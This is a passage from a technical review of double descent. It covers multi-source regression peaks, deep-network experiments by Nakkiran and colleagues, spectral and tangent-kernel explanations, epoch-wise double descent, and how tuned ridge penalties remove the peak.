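where R = 1 − p/d is the share of the signal that the p combinations leave out.

While p is below n₁, the small inputs of the second source have almost no weight in the squared loss, so the fit is effectively ordinary least squares on the first source, with its usual peak at p = n₁. Above n₁, the model fits the first source almost exactly, and the second source determines the fit in the remaining p − n₁ directions. As p grows, the factor p/(p − n₁) falls, as in an ordinary second descent, while n₂/(n − p) rises towards the next peak at p = n.

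With 500 examples from each source and 2,000 inputs, the error is 7.8 at p = 450, 3.8 at p = 700 and 6.2 at p = 900, compared with 1 for predicting zero. The peak at p = 500 is finite for any positive δ, and is about 38 when δ = 0.0001. More sources give more peaks. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob pooled four sources of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, with variances from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, and found peaks at 50, 150, 350 and 600 features. Sources whose variances decay at different rates across the inputs also produced an extra peak.

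They repeated the two-source experiment with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and again found a peak at n₁. The images were real, but a random linear function generated the targets, and the second source consisted of scaled-down images. They suggest that such differences in scale could arise when two hospitals record the same measurements in different units. But in their model the second source's targets shrink along with its inputs, and changing the units of the inputs alone would not cause that. Dividing the second source's inputs and targets by √δ would make the two sources identical and leave only the peak at p = n. They discuss the large gap in error between the sources as a fairness problem, but the same shrinkage accounts for it, since each source has the same error relative to the size of its targets.

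*Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (Li and Sonthalia, 2024) adds a ridge penalty. The clean inputs lie along a line in a high-dimensional space, and noise of equal variance is added in every direction, so the covariance has one large eigenvalue and many equal small ones. Li and Sonthalia prove that the error can peak while p is below n, and that changing the penalty moves the peak. They argue that the peak's position depends on the eigenvectors of the sample covariance as well as its eigenvalues.

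### What remains of the rule "peak at p = n"

The rule holds only for one particular peak. In the random-feature model and the pooled data, the unpenalised error diverges where the whole feature matrix becomes square. At that point p must be the number of linearly independent columns, so each random vector in Liao and colleagues' model counts twice, once for its cosine and once for its sine.

The rule is wrong if it is taken to mean that there are no other peaks. When parts of the data have very different scales, the error can also peak where the dominant part alone forms a square matrix. That may happen when n equals the number of strong inputs, or when p equals the number of examples from the source with the largest inputs. These extra peaks are finite, and they appear only if there is residual error to magnify and the weaker parts don't regularise the fit too strongly. Predicting them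 requires knowing the scales in the data as well as the parameter counts.

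## Deep image and translation networks: model size and data size

Random-feature models keep their features fixed, so the algebra of linear regression applies to them. A deep network learns its features during training, and no comparable formula gives its test error. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers and translation models of many sizes, each for a long, fixed time, and compared their errors.

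### The networks and their training

One family of image classifiers was a five-layer convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns. Its first four layers had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters. The other was ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network with shortcut connections that skip layers. The widths of its four groups of layers followed the same pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues varied k and kept the depth fixed. The standard ResNet-18 has k = 64. At that width the CNN has 1,558,026 parameters, and doubling k roughly quadruples that number.

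The training images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-100 has only 500 for each of its 100 classes. The loss was cross-entropy. Most ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Most CNNs trained for 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), about 1,280 epochs on the full dataset. Few runs used weight decay, but many used data augmentation, which randomly shifts and mirrors the training images.

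For translation they used transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. They varied the length of the vector that represents each word or piece of a word, scaled the width of the other layers in proportion, and trained each model for 80,000 steps.

"Deep Double Descent" adds label noise at level p by giving each training image a random wrong label with probability p and keeping that label throughout training. Most of the paper's plots show the error on correctly labelled test images, but the opening plot, for ResNet-18s at 15% noise, uses test labels with the same noise. If a network is wrong on a fraction e of the images, the opening plot shows an error of 0.15 + 0.83e, so a true error of 10% appears as about 23%.

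### Where the peak appeared

With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the ResNet-18s' test error plateaued around the interpolation threshold. Adding label noise turned the plateau into a peak, which became more prominent as the noise increased. On CIFAR-100, the same networks had a peak without added noise.

| Training data | Network | Optimiser | Added noise | Test error near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
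| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Adam | 0% | Plateau |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Adam | 5–20% | Peak |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | SGD | 0% | No peak |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | SGD | 10–20% | Peak |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, no augmentation | Adam | 0% | Peak |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Adam | 0–20% | Peak |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN | SGD | 0% | Peak |
| Translated sentences | Transformer | Adam | 0% | Peak in test loss |

For CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 without noise or augmentation, test error showed a peak with Adam but not with SGD. *Dropout Drops Double Descent* (2023) reports that dropout, which switches off random units during training, removed the peak for five-layer CNNs trained with Adam at 0% noise and with SGD at 20% noise.

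Label noise, augmentation and extra examples all make the training data harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. This is good evidence that the peak follows the threshold rather than staying at a fixed width, though the match isn't exact. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, whose threshold was at k = 18. With augmentation, their test error peaked at a smaller width, possibly because k controls model size too coarsely. In the ResNet-18 layout, k = 18 gives about 880,000 parameters, or 18 per training image. A rule of one parameter per image, or one per image and class, would have put the threshold at a smaller network.

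Nakkiran and colleagues also combined the predictions of five ResNet-18s by vote. This helped most near the threshold, where separately trained networks should disagree most if the random-feature theory applies to them. Each network was trained with a different draw of the 15% label noise, so the vote averaged over the noise as well as the starting weights.

### When more data raised the loss

The German-to-English dataset has 160,000 sentences from translated TED talks, and the English-to-French sample has 200,000. The transformers' test loss peaked on both datasets as the models grew, even without added noise.

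Nakkiran and colleagues then trained on samples of 4,000 and 18,000 from the German-to-English data. Test loss was lower with 18,000 samples at most model sizes, but it peaked at a larger model. For some sizes in between, the model trained on 4.5 times as much data had the higher test loss, because a model of that size could fit 4,000 samples easily but 18,000 only barely. Adding examples also raised test loss in Nakkiran's linear regression with 1,000 inputs, where it brought the fit closer to the threshold.

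The effect was milder for CNNs on CIFAR-10. At some widths, training on two or four times as many images did not improve test error. More data did help networks that were clearly smaller or larger than these.

These results required training to the end. When training stopped at the best time, more data always helped the translation models and many of the other peaks disappeared, but ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without added noise still showed double descent, even with the best stopping time at each width. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary for a general audience, limits the claim to training without early stopping or regularisation.

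The region where more data hurts test performance may be easy to miss. In *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, Zhouluo (2026) trained several kinds of network on 5,000 to 50,000 CIFAR images without explicit regularisation. More data consistently improved the results, but more complex models did not reliably do better. Zhouluo used only five sample sizes and compared networks of different designs, so a narrow peak in test error could have fallen between the settings tested.

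### Effective model complexity

A parameter count can't locate the threshold when augmentation, label noise and training time all move it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure size by how many examples a training procedure can fit. Let T be the whole procedure, including the architecture, optimiser and training time. Let D be the source of labelled examples and ε a small tolerance. The effective model complexity is

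$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T)=\max\big\{\,n:\ \mathbb E_{S\sim D^n}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\big]\le\varepsilon\,\big\},$$

where S is a random training set of n examples and Error_S is the average error on it. In words, it is the largest number of examples on which T reaches an average training error of at most ε. For unpenalised linear regression with noisy targets and ε = 0, this is p. In a deep network, longer training can raise it, which led Nakkiran and colleagues to look for double descent in training time as well.

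Their hypothesis applies to "natural" data and procedures based on neural networks:

- If the effective complexity is sufficiently smaller than n, any change to T that increases it will lower the test error.
- If it is sufficiently larger than n, any such change will also lower the test error.
- If it is close to n, such a change may lower or raise the test error.

"Deep Double Descent" calls its hypothesis informal, and the main gap is that "sufficiently" is left undefined. The paper describes a critical interval around the threshold, but the interval's width depends on the data and the training procedure in ways that are not yet understood. Unless someone fixes the interval in advance, the hypothesis can't fail a test, because a defender can say that any larger model that does worse was still inside the interval. In the earlier regression with 40 examples and features in random order, the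 test error rose from the first feature, so the critical interval would have to start at zero.

The tolerance ε is also arbitrary. Nakkiran and colleagues use 0.1 and say they have no principled way to choose it. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and a classifier learns the true classes perfectly but memorises none of the wrong labels. Its average training error is 10%, so with ε = 0.1 it still counts as fitting a dataset of any size.

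The second part of the hypothesis fails for some linear models. In the Gaussian regression with equal variances and a strong signal, the excess error rose again far past the threshold. Restricting the hypothesis to natural data and neural networks excludes this case, but nobody has defined which data are natural. The hypothesis is therefore a useful guide to where a peak may occur, but it doesn't predict whether one will occur or how high it will be.

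### Do the peaks depend on wrong labels?

The best-known plots in *Deep Double Descent* are the opening curve and a coloured map of test error against model size and training time. Both show ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels wrong. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019), a widely read blog post, calls double descent "a highly universal phenomenon". Readers of such summaries could easily miss that the peak in the ResNet-18 curve becomes a plateau without added label noise.

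The objection holds for that plot, but the translation and CIFAR-100 results show that a peak doesn't require added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, without added noise, to resist small deliberate changes. The error on test images altered this way had a prominent peak.

They also offer a theoretical reply. Suppose the wrong labels come from a fixed, hidden rule that looks random to the network. The labels then contain no randomness, and a perfect predictor exists. But the network faces the same task, so its error curve should not change. On this view, label noise is one way to produce a mismatch between the data and what the model can express. This agrees with the regression results, in which misfit and noise contributed to the residual error in the same way.

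However, a dataset can contain wrong labels even when no noise is added. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that the test error of two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images fell steadily without added noise and peaked at 10% and 20% noise. Five-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10 had a peak at every noise level, including zero. Gu suggests that CIFAR-10 itself contains more wrong labels than MNIST. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Nakkiran and colleagues also trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 with SGD and found no peak at 0% noise. Gu's runs lasted 200 epochs with a decreasing learning rate, so the training schedule probably matters as well.

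Large peaks in test error have mostly required added noise and long training in ordinary image classification. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers (transformers applied to images). It suggests that early stopping and similar practices may be the reason.

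### When a wide network behaves as a linear model

The spectral explanation carries over to a network directly if training barely changes its weights. Let θ be the network's parameters, θ₀ their random starting values and f(x; θ) its output. For small changes,

$$f(x;\theta)\;\approx\; f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_{j=1}^{p}(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}(x;\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in θ − θ₀. The features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter, fixed at their starting values. Training on squared loss is then linear regression on a matrix J, with one column for each parameter and one row for each output on each training example. The inner products of the feature vectors form the neural tangent kernel.

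Huang and Deng explain that the approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity, if the weights are scaled in a particular way. Suppose the output is a sum over H hidden units divided by √H. The output then changes by an amount of order 1 when every unit changes by only about 1/√H in a coordinated direction. Physicists call this lazy training. If the sum is divided by H instead, each unit has to change by an amount of order 1, and the network learns new features.

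In the lazy regime, J replaces X in the earlier formulas. With K outputs per example, J becomes square at p = nK. For Belkin and colleagues' 4,000 MNIST images, this puts the threshold at about 50 hidden units. The peak occurs near the narrowest network that can fit the data, but the linear approximation is best for very wide networks, so the theory is least reliable at the peak it is meant to explain.

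### Gaussian processes with one finite layer

El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2024), in *Double-Descent Curves in Neural Networks*, apply the spectral argument to deep networks with random weights. When every layer of such a network is infinitely wide, its outputs form a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel K(x, x′) gives their covariance. El Harzli and colleagues make every hidden layer infinitely wide except the last, which has N units. The kernel then becomes an average over those units,

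$$K_N(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\phi_k(x)\,\phi_k(x'),$$

where φ_k(x) is the output of unit k. The average of K_N over random weights is K, and its variance is of order 1/N.

On n training examples, K_N gives an n × n matrix of rank at most N. When N is less than n, some of its eigenvalues are zero. At N = n, its smallest eigenvalues are close to zero, and as N grows further, its spectrum approaches that of K. El Harzli and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues follow a version of the Marchenko–Pastur law that uses the spectrum of K instead of assuming equal variances. The test error depends on the averages of the inverse eigenvalues and of their squares. The error diverges at N = n as the regularisation goes to zero, and approaches a finite limit as N goes to infinity.

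For MNIST zeros and ones, the formulas predicted a spectrum close to the simulated one with 300 images and 600 units. They also predicted the shape of the error curve correctly, but not its exact values.

This extends the random-matrix result to features from networks of any depth. But the hidden weights are fixed at random values, and only the output layer is fitted. The model is still a random-feature model, though with more elaborate features, so it can't be used to establish what happens when training changes those features.

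### Spectra of trained networks

In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 images from MNIST or FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), using squared loss and adjusting both layers. At several points in training, they measured the smallest positive eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the hidden units' activations. This eigenvalue dipped in networks with about 1,000 hidden units, both at the start and after 100,000 updates. The test error had a small peak at about the same width.

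With three hidden layers, the dip came when the last hidden layer had about as many units as there were images. The dip was deeper than with one hidden layer, and test error rose more. Narrow earlier layers worsened the conditioning further, so the arrangement of the parameters mattered as well as their number.

A different matrix gives a different threshold. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* concerns the Hessian of the training loss. It compares the loss on an example before and after adding that example to the training set, and derives a lower bound on the test loss for networks with one output. When the training loss is near zero, the bound is approximately

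$$\text{test loss}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{C}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian and C depends on the errors and derivatives at new inputs. For squared loss and a nearly exact fit, the Hessian is JᵀJ/n, with the derivatives now taken at the trained weights. The bound therefore contains the same small singular values as linear regression, without requiring the weights to stay near their starting point. Proving that it diverges does require an assumption that training changes the smallest eigenvalue by at most a constant factor.

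The experiments used networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly. On a reduced version of MNIST with squared loss, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue approached zero and the test loss peaked around p = nK. This is the most direct evidence that the spectral account applies to networks with a trained first layer.

The peak appears at different widths in the two sets of experiments. For Kuzborskij and colleagues' 1,000 MNIST images, nK is 10,000, and a network with about 13 hidden units has that many parameters. They found the peak near 1,000 units, where the network has 795,010 parameters. One would expect a peak there if the first layer changed little and the output layer did most of the fitting. The first layer's derivatives still add to the tangent kernel, much as a ridge penalty does, which may be why the peak was small.

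Small eigenvalues also slow gradient descent, and unfinished training can raise the test error. In linear regression with a step size of 0.1, about 14% of the initial squared error remains after 1,000 steps along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, and almost none remains along one with eigenvalue 1. Kuzborskij and colleagues show that unfinished training can cause a peak even when the targets are an exact linear function of the inputs. So when a trained network has a small eigenvalue next to a peak, we can't tell from that alone whether the network has magnified the residual error or hasn't finished learning.

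Cross-entropy, the loss used for the ResNets, complicates the account further. *Phenomenology of Double Descent* reports a peak in test loss near p = n instead of nK, with only a slight peak in the error rate. Near this threshold all the eigenvalues of the Hessian collapsed, including the largest, because the curvature of cross-entropy depends on the network's confidence. With two classes and a predicted probability q, the curvature in the output is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.001 at q = 0.999. A vanishing Hessian may therefore mean only that the network assigns probabilities close to 1 to its training labels. Wider networks still had a positive training loss after 80,000 epochs, and it is unclear why their probabilities approached 1 more slowly.

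*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) accounts for changes in the features during training by approximating the network linearly at each step and adding up the changes in its output. This gives a trained network an effective number of parameters, as Curth and colleagues did for trees and regression. On CIFAR-10, larger networks could fit the training images more closely but did not necessarily use more effective parameters on new images.

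### How learned features change the peak

Recent theory has begun to model learned features directly. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) describes a spectrum with a few large eigenvalues, which carry the learned signal, and a bulk of smaller ones. It predicts that a network that learns features can still have a peak in test error near n = d², where d is the input dimension, but only if the regularisation is weak enough to leave the bulk in place.

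*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a model that learns features with one that uses a fixed kernel. The feature learner's error peaked near d² training examples and the kernel learner's near D², where D is much larger than d. A second stage of training substantially reduced the feature learner's peak but did not remove it. At 36,864 examples, between the two peaks, the generalisation error was 0.421 for the feature learner and 0.675 for the kernel learner. Because feature learning moved the peak to a much smaller dataset, a calculation based on the fixed kernel would have overestimated the number of examples at which the error peaks.

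The training schedule can also change the test-error curve for networks large enough to fit the training data. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), one-hidden-layer networks trained on MNIST showed a "double ascent", a further rise in test error at large widths. Retraining with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 epochs gave low test errors and restored the double descent. Huang and Deng say that a complete theory for nonlinear deep networks "remains elusive". The spectrum at the start of training cannot explain why the same architecture and data gave two different outcomes, so such a theory would have to predict the features that a training schedule produces.

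## Test error that falls, rises and falls during training

The curves so far compare trained models that differ in size or in the amount of training data. Nakkiran and colleagues also tracked the test error of a single network during training and found that it could fall, rise and fall again. They called this epoch-wise double descent and gave it the same explanation as the model-size curve, but later work suggests a different cause.

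### Which networks showed the curve

The clearest case was ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. In wide networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. In networks that could only just fit the training data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose. In the smallest networks, it fell throughout. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* reports a similar division among convolutional networks, where test error fell, rose and fell again only in networks wider than the threshold of k = 15.

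Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with three optimisers and three types of learning-rate schedule, and test error reliably fell, rose and fell again during training. Label noise mattered more than the optimiser or schedule. ResNets showed the pattern on both CIFAR datasets with 10% or 20% wrong labels, but not without added noise. The translation models did not show it either. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, however, error peaked with model size even without added noise, so error can peak with model size without peaking during training.

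Their explanation was that effective model complexity grows with training time, which takes a large network across the interpolation threshold partway through training.

Label noise may not be the only trigger. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes large networks that sort simulated collider events into four classes. Test error fell, rose and fell again with 7 million events in which the classes had their natural, very unequal proportions, but not with 800,000 events split equally among the classes. The paper's explanation is that imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features, but the first dataset was also almost nine times as large.

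### Two directions learned at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, derive the curve from linear regression with far more examples than inputs. Let the inputs be independent with variances $s_i$ and true coefficients $\beta_i$, and let gradient descent start from zero with step size η. After t steps, a fraction $q_i=(1-\eta s_i)^t$ of each coefficient is still missing. The contribution of direction i to the excess error is approximately

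$$U_i(t)=s_i\beta_i^2\,q_i^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-q_i)^2 .$$

The first term is signal the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise it has already fitted. Their sum is U-shaped in $t$ and reaches its minimum earlier when $s_i$ is larger.

Heckel and Yilmaz plot two directions with variances 1 and 0.0225, coefficients 1.5 and 10, and a step size of 0.05. Both directions carry the same amount of signal, 2.25, but gradient descent learns the first about 44 times faster. With σ²/n = 2, the formula gives:

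| Step | First direction | Second direction | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 77 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The total error falls while the model learns the first direction, rises while it fits noise there, and falls again as it learns the second direction. In this example, the error then rises a second time because the second direction also has noise. For the error to stay low at the end of training, the slow directions need more signal or less noise than the fast ones. The solvable model in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* meets this condition by putting noise only in directions whose sample eigenvalue is at least 1.

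Test error rises in this example only when there is a lot of noise. With 100 examples, σ²/n = 2 means a noise variance of 200, compared with a signal of 4.5. At σ²/n = 0.1, the first direction's error rises by only 0.004 after its minimum, and the fall in the second direction's error outweighs that rise. In real problems, test error can rise with less noise per example, since a hundred fast directions would each add σ²/n.

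No matrix in this calculation is close to singular. The eigenvalues determine only how fast training fits each direction. When examples far outnumber inputs, fitted noise adds the same σ²/n to the error in every direction, however small the inputs' variance in that direction.

### Matching the speeds

If the speeds cause the bump, changing them should remove it. In the example, raising the second direction's step size from 0.05 to 2.22 makes the errors in both directions reach their minimum near step 15. The total error there is 2.12, compared with a minimum of 3.06 with the original step size. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that the lowest achievable error comes from step sizes that make all the minima coincide.

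They then tried this on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the large singular values of the derivative matrix J belonged mostly to the last layer's weights, so that layer learned fastest. Giving it a smaller step size removed the bump and lowered the best test error. Slowing the later half of the layers in ResNet-18 also removed the bump. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* lists these layer-wise learning rates among the more broadly useful methods inspired by double descent.

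In *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021), Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues solved a related linear model for any ratio of examples to inputs. A fixed matrix stretches one group of features more than another, and its condition number κ is the ratio between the two. With κ = 100, the test error falls, rises and falls again. They describe the more stretched features as 100 times faster to learn, but in their formulas the learning speed is proportional to the squared singular value, so the ratio is 10,000. With κ = 100,000, the model barely learns the slow features in any practical training time, so the test error only falls and then rises, as in the classical U-shaped curve.

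Weight decay can also prevent the second descent. In the linear model, t steps of gradient descent act roughly like a ridge penalty of 1/(ηt), and weight decay adds to that penalty. Strong enough weight decay therefore keeps the model from ever learning the slow features. Pezeshki and colleagues saw the same sequence as in the linear model when they trained wide ResNet-18s with 15% wrong labels, averaging over 50 runs. Weak weight decay gave a double descent, intermediate weight decay gave a U-shaped curve, and strong weight decay prevented overfitting.

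These linear models have one layer of fitted weights. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) cautions that double descent in deeper models may have additional causes that the one-layer theory misses.

### A peak from unfinished training

Training time can also affect the model-size curve. Kuzborskij and colleagues studied linear regression after a fixed number T of gradient steps. When p exceeds n and the targets are noise-free, they bound the excess error by

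$$\mathbb E\big[(1-\eta\,\ell_{\min})^{2T}\big]\big(\|\beta^*\|^2+\nu^2(p+2)\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|(I-X^+X)\beta^*\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the sample covariance and ν² is the variance of the random starting coefficients. The last term is the familiar bias from uncovered directions. The first is optimisation error, the part of the solution that gradient descent has not reached yet.

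For large Gaussian problems with η = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the factor $(1-\eta\,\ell_{\min})^{2T}$ is about 0.0002 at γ = 0.5, 0.77 at γ = 0.9 and almost zero at γ = 2. The optimisation error therefore peaks near p = n (γ = 1). In their simulation with 20 examples and up to 100 inputs, the test error also peaked there, although the targets contained no noise. The exact least-squares solution would have zero error at p = n, so they conclude that optimisation alone explains double descent in noiseless regression.

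This conclusion holds when the model includes every relevant input. Trefethen's polynomials also had noise-free targets, but the model could not express the whole function, and the finished fit still had a peak.

The two kinds of peak respond to training in opposite ways. With a hundred times as many steps, the factor at γ = 0.9 is negligible, so the optimisation peak shrinks. Label noise adds a term proportional to $\sigma^2/(n\,\ell_{\min}^2)$ to the bound, which more training does not reduce. The bound is loose because it treats the entire true coefficient vector as lying along the slowest direction. It also needs rapidly decaying input variances to keep the bias small, whereas the calculation of $\ell_{\min}$ assumes equal variances.

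### Random features followed through time

Bodin and Macris (*Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, 2021) calculated the test error of random-feature regression at every moment of training, in the same large-size limit as Mei and Montanari. Their derivation assumes without proof that certain random quantities converge to their averages, but the calculated error closely matched simulations.

Near the threshold p = n, the test error falls to a minimum between times 1 and 10 on their scale, and the peak develops only later. In the model with two peaks, the peak at n = d appears to form before the one at n = p, as d'Ascoli and colleagues had seen in trained networks.

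The test error also has a separate bump away from the threshold. It falls, rises and falls again with twice as many features as examples, noisy targets, large random starting weights and a small ridge penalty. On a logarithmic time axis, the bump is long and low, and the second descent starts far later than the first. In much wider models, the test error can instead fall in two steps separated by a plateau, long after the training error has settled.

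The two time scales probably come from the two parts of the feature matrix in Mei and Montanari's approximation. Gradient descent fits the linear part early because its eigenvalues are large, and fits the noise-like part later because its eigenvalues are small. Bodin and Macris do not themselves attribute the bump to these two parts.

### Clean and mislabelled images inside a network

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (January 2026) looked at what happens inside networks during the second descent. They gave about 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained three fully connected networks, with seven, five and three layers. They trained the largest for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million. Throughout training, they measured the loss on correctly labelled and mislabelled images separately.

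Only the seven-layer network had a second descent in test loss. For the first 100 epochs, it fitted only the correctly labelled images. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also learned the wrong labels, and test loss rose. Test loss then fell, even though the network already fitted most of the wrong labels and went on to fit them slightly better, so the improvement did not come from unlearning them.

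To see how a network could fit both correctly labelled and mislabelled images, Kubo and colleagues compared the average activations for the two groups within one true class, such as frogs. The cosine similarity between the two averages fell during training, most in the layers near the output. In the five- and seven-layer networks, the averages began to separate at about epoch 1,000, when the loss on wrong labels started to drop steeply. Test images that the network classified correctly had activations close to those of correctly labelled training images, and misclassified test images had activations similar to those of mislabelled training images.

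Some separation is unavoidable, because a network that gives two frog images different labels must treat them differently somewhere. Separation also can't be sufficient for a second descent, since the five-layer network separated its images about as well and its test error didn't fall a second time.

Kubo and colleagues also found one unit in the second hidden layer whose activation grew to more than ten times the typical size, starting at about the time test loss began to fall. The activation varied with the image's true class and hardly at all with its assigned label. They propose that this unit compresses the common patterns into a small part of the network, which leaves the rest free to memorise wrong labels. But similar units appeared late in training in the two smaller networks, which had no second descent. The researchers also did not test the effect of removing the unit, so their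 explanation is still a hypothesis.

All three networks ended up fitting the clean and wrong labels about equally well, so an explanation based on effective model complexity gives no obvious reason why only one of them should recover. Kubo and colleagues say their results agree with the size regimes of Nakkiran and colleagues, but their smallest network overfitted and their middle one did not, the reverse of the earlier order.

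*Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that the test images a network gets right during the second descent often differ from those it began to misclassify while overfitting, and that most of the training images it memorises late have clean labels. This is consistent with the network learning hard but genuine patterns last. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), however, reports that a new linear classifier fitted to the network's features predicted the clean labels better than the network's own output did, so part of the damage was in the output layer. The features also deteriorated while test error rose, which fixed-feature models cannot reproduce.

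### Whether this is the model-size peak again

The epoch-wise curve comes mainly from a different spectral effect than the model-size peak. In linear regression, the model-size peak is present in the finished fit and comes from dividing residual error by singular values close to zero. The epoch-wise bump arises because gradient descent fits directions with different eigenvalues at different speeds. Heckel and Yilmaz's example produces the bump with two inputs and any large number of examples, far from p = n, and matching the step sizes removes it. They also found that the variance of their convolutional network kept increasing throughout training, whereas the variance in linear regression rises and then falls as the model grows past the threshold.

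The two effects can still combine. Suppose gradient descent has fitted p₁ fast features and barely fitted the slow ones. The model is then close to least squares on p₁ features. The signal from the slow features acts as residual error, and the usual factor of about n/(n − p₁) magnifies it. When p₁ is close to n, the bump in test error during training therefore includes a threshold peak, which shrinks as the model fits the slow features. For the same reason, one factor in Pezeshki and colleagues' solution diverges at n = p₁.

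This overlap may explain why some results tie the bump to the threshold. In the solvable model of *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, the bump occurs only near p = n. In deep networks, the bump may require a large model simply because a network that is too small never finishes fitting the wrong labels. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations in a network that learns its own features.

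### What early stopping does

Near p = n, early stopping avoids the peak, as the dip in Bodin and Macris's curves shows. For the epoch-wise curve, early stopping can end training too soon. A common version stops when the error on held-out data has not improved for a few epochs, so training ends soon after the first minimum, before the error falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, with 10% of the labels wrong, the error could be lower at the end of training than at the first minimum.

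How often the second descent matters depends on the amount of label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* tested ResNet-18s with up to 10% wrong labels, averaging over ten runs. In the wider networks, test error rose and fell again when more than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong, but at the higher noise levels the second minimum was no better than the first. Early stopping therefore lost accuracy only at intermediate noise levels. The upper end of that range evidently varies with the training procedure, since Nakkiran and colleagues still saw a gain from training longer at 10%. Matching the learning speeds avoids the choice between two minima, and in Heckel and Yilmaz's five-layer network it also improved the early-stopped model.

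## Tuned regularisation: regression curves without a peak

Early stopping and ridge penalties can both flatten the peak, but the earlier examples used penalties fixed in advance. For independent inputs, a short calculation gives the best penalty, which removes the peak.

### The best penalty for independent inputs

Consider again linear regression on independent Gaussian inputs, with true coefficients of squared length r² and noise variance σ². Any one direction holds r²/p of the squared length on average. Ridge regression leaves a fraction $\lambda/(d_j^2+\lambda)$ of the coefficient along direction j unlearned and multiplies the noise there by $d_j/(d_j^2+\lambda)$. The direction therefore adds

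$$\frac{(r^2/p)\,\lambda^2+\sigma^2 d_j^2}{(d_j^2+\lambda)^2}$$

to the excess error. Its derivative with respect to λ is

$$\frac{2d_j^2\,\big(\lambda r^2/p-\sigma^2\big)}{(d_j^2+\lambda)^3},$$

which changes from negative to positive at

$$\lambda=\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{r^2}.$$

The best penalty does not depend on the singular value, so it is the same in every direction and for every n. With this penalty, each direction adds only $\sigma^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$.

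Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues use this expression in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) to prove that more data never hurts tuned ridge regression in this model. A new example adds a row to X, which cannot lower any of the singular values, and each term falls as its singular value grows. The result holds for any true coefficients and any finite n and p. They prove the same for every penalty above the best one. By the same algebra, the result also holds for penalties down to half the best one.

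At p = n, averaging over the Marchenko–Pastur law gives

$$\text{excess error}\;\to\;\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{4r^2}{\sigma^2}}-1\right).$$

With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04 this is 0.18, where the unpenalised error is infinite. The same calculation at other ratios gives:

| γ = p/n | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.18 |
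| 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

From the bottom row of the table to the top, the number of examples increases with p fixed, and the tuned error falls at every step. Away from the threshold, the penalty makes almost no difference.

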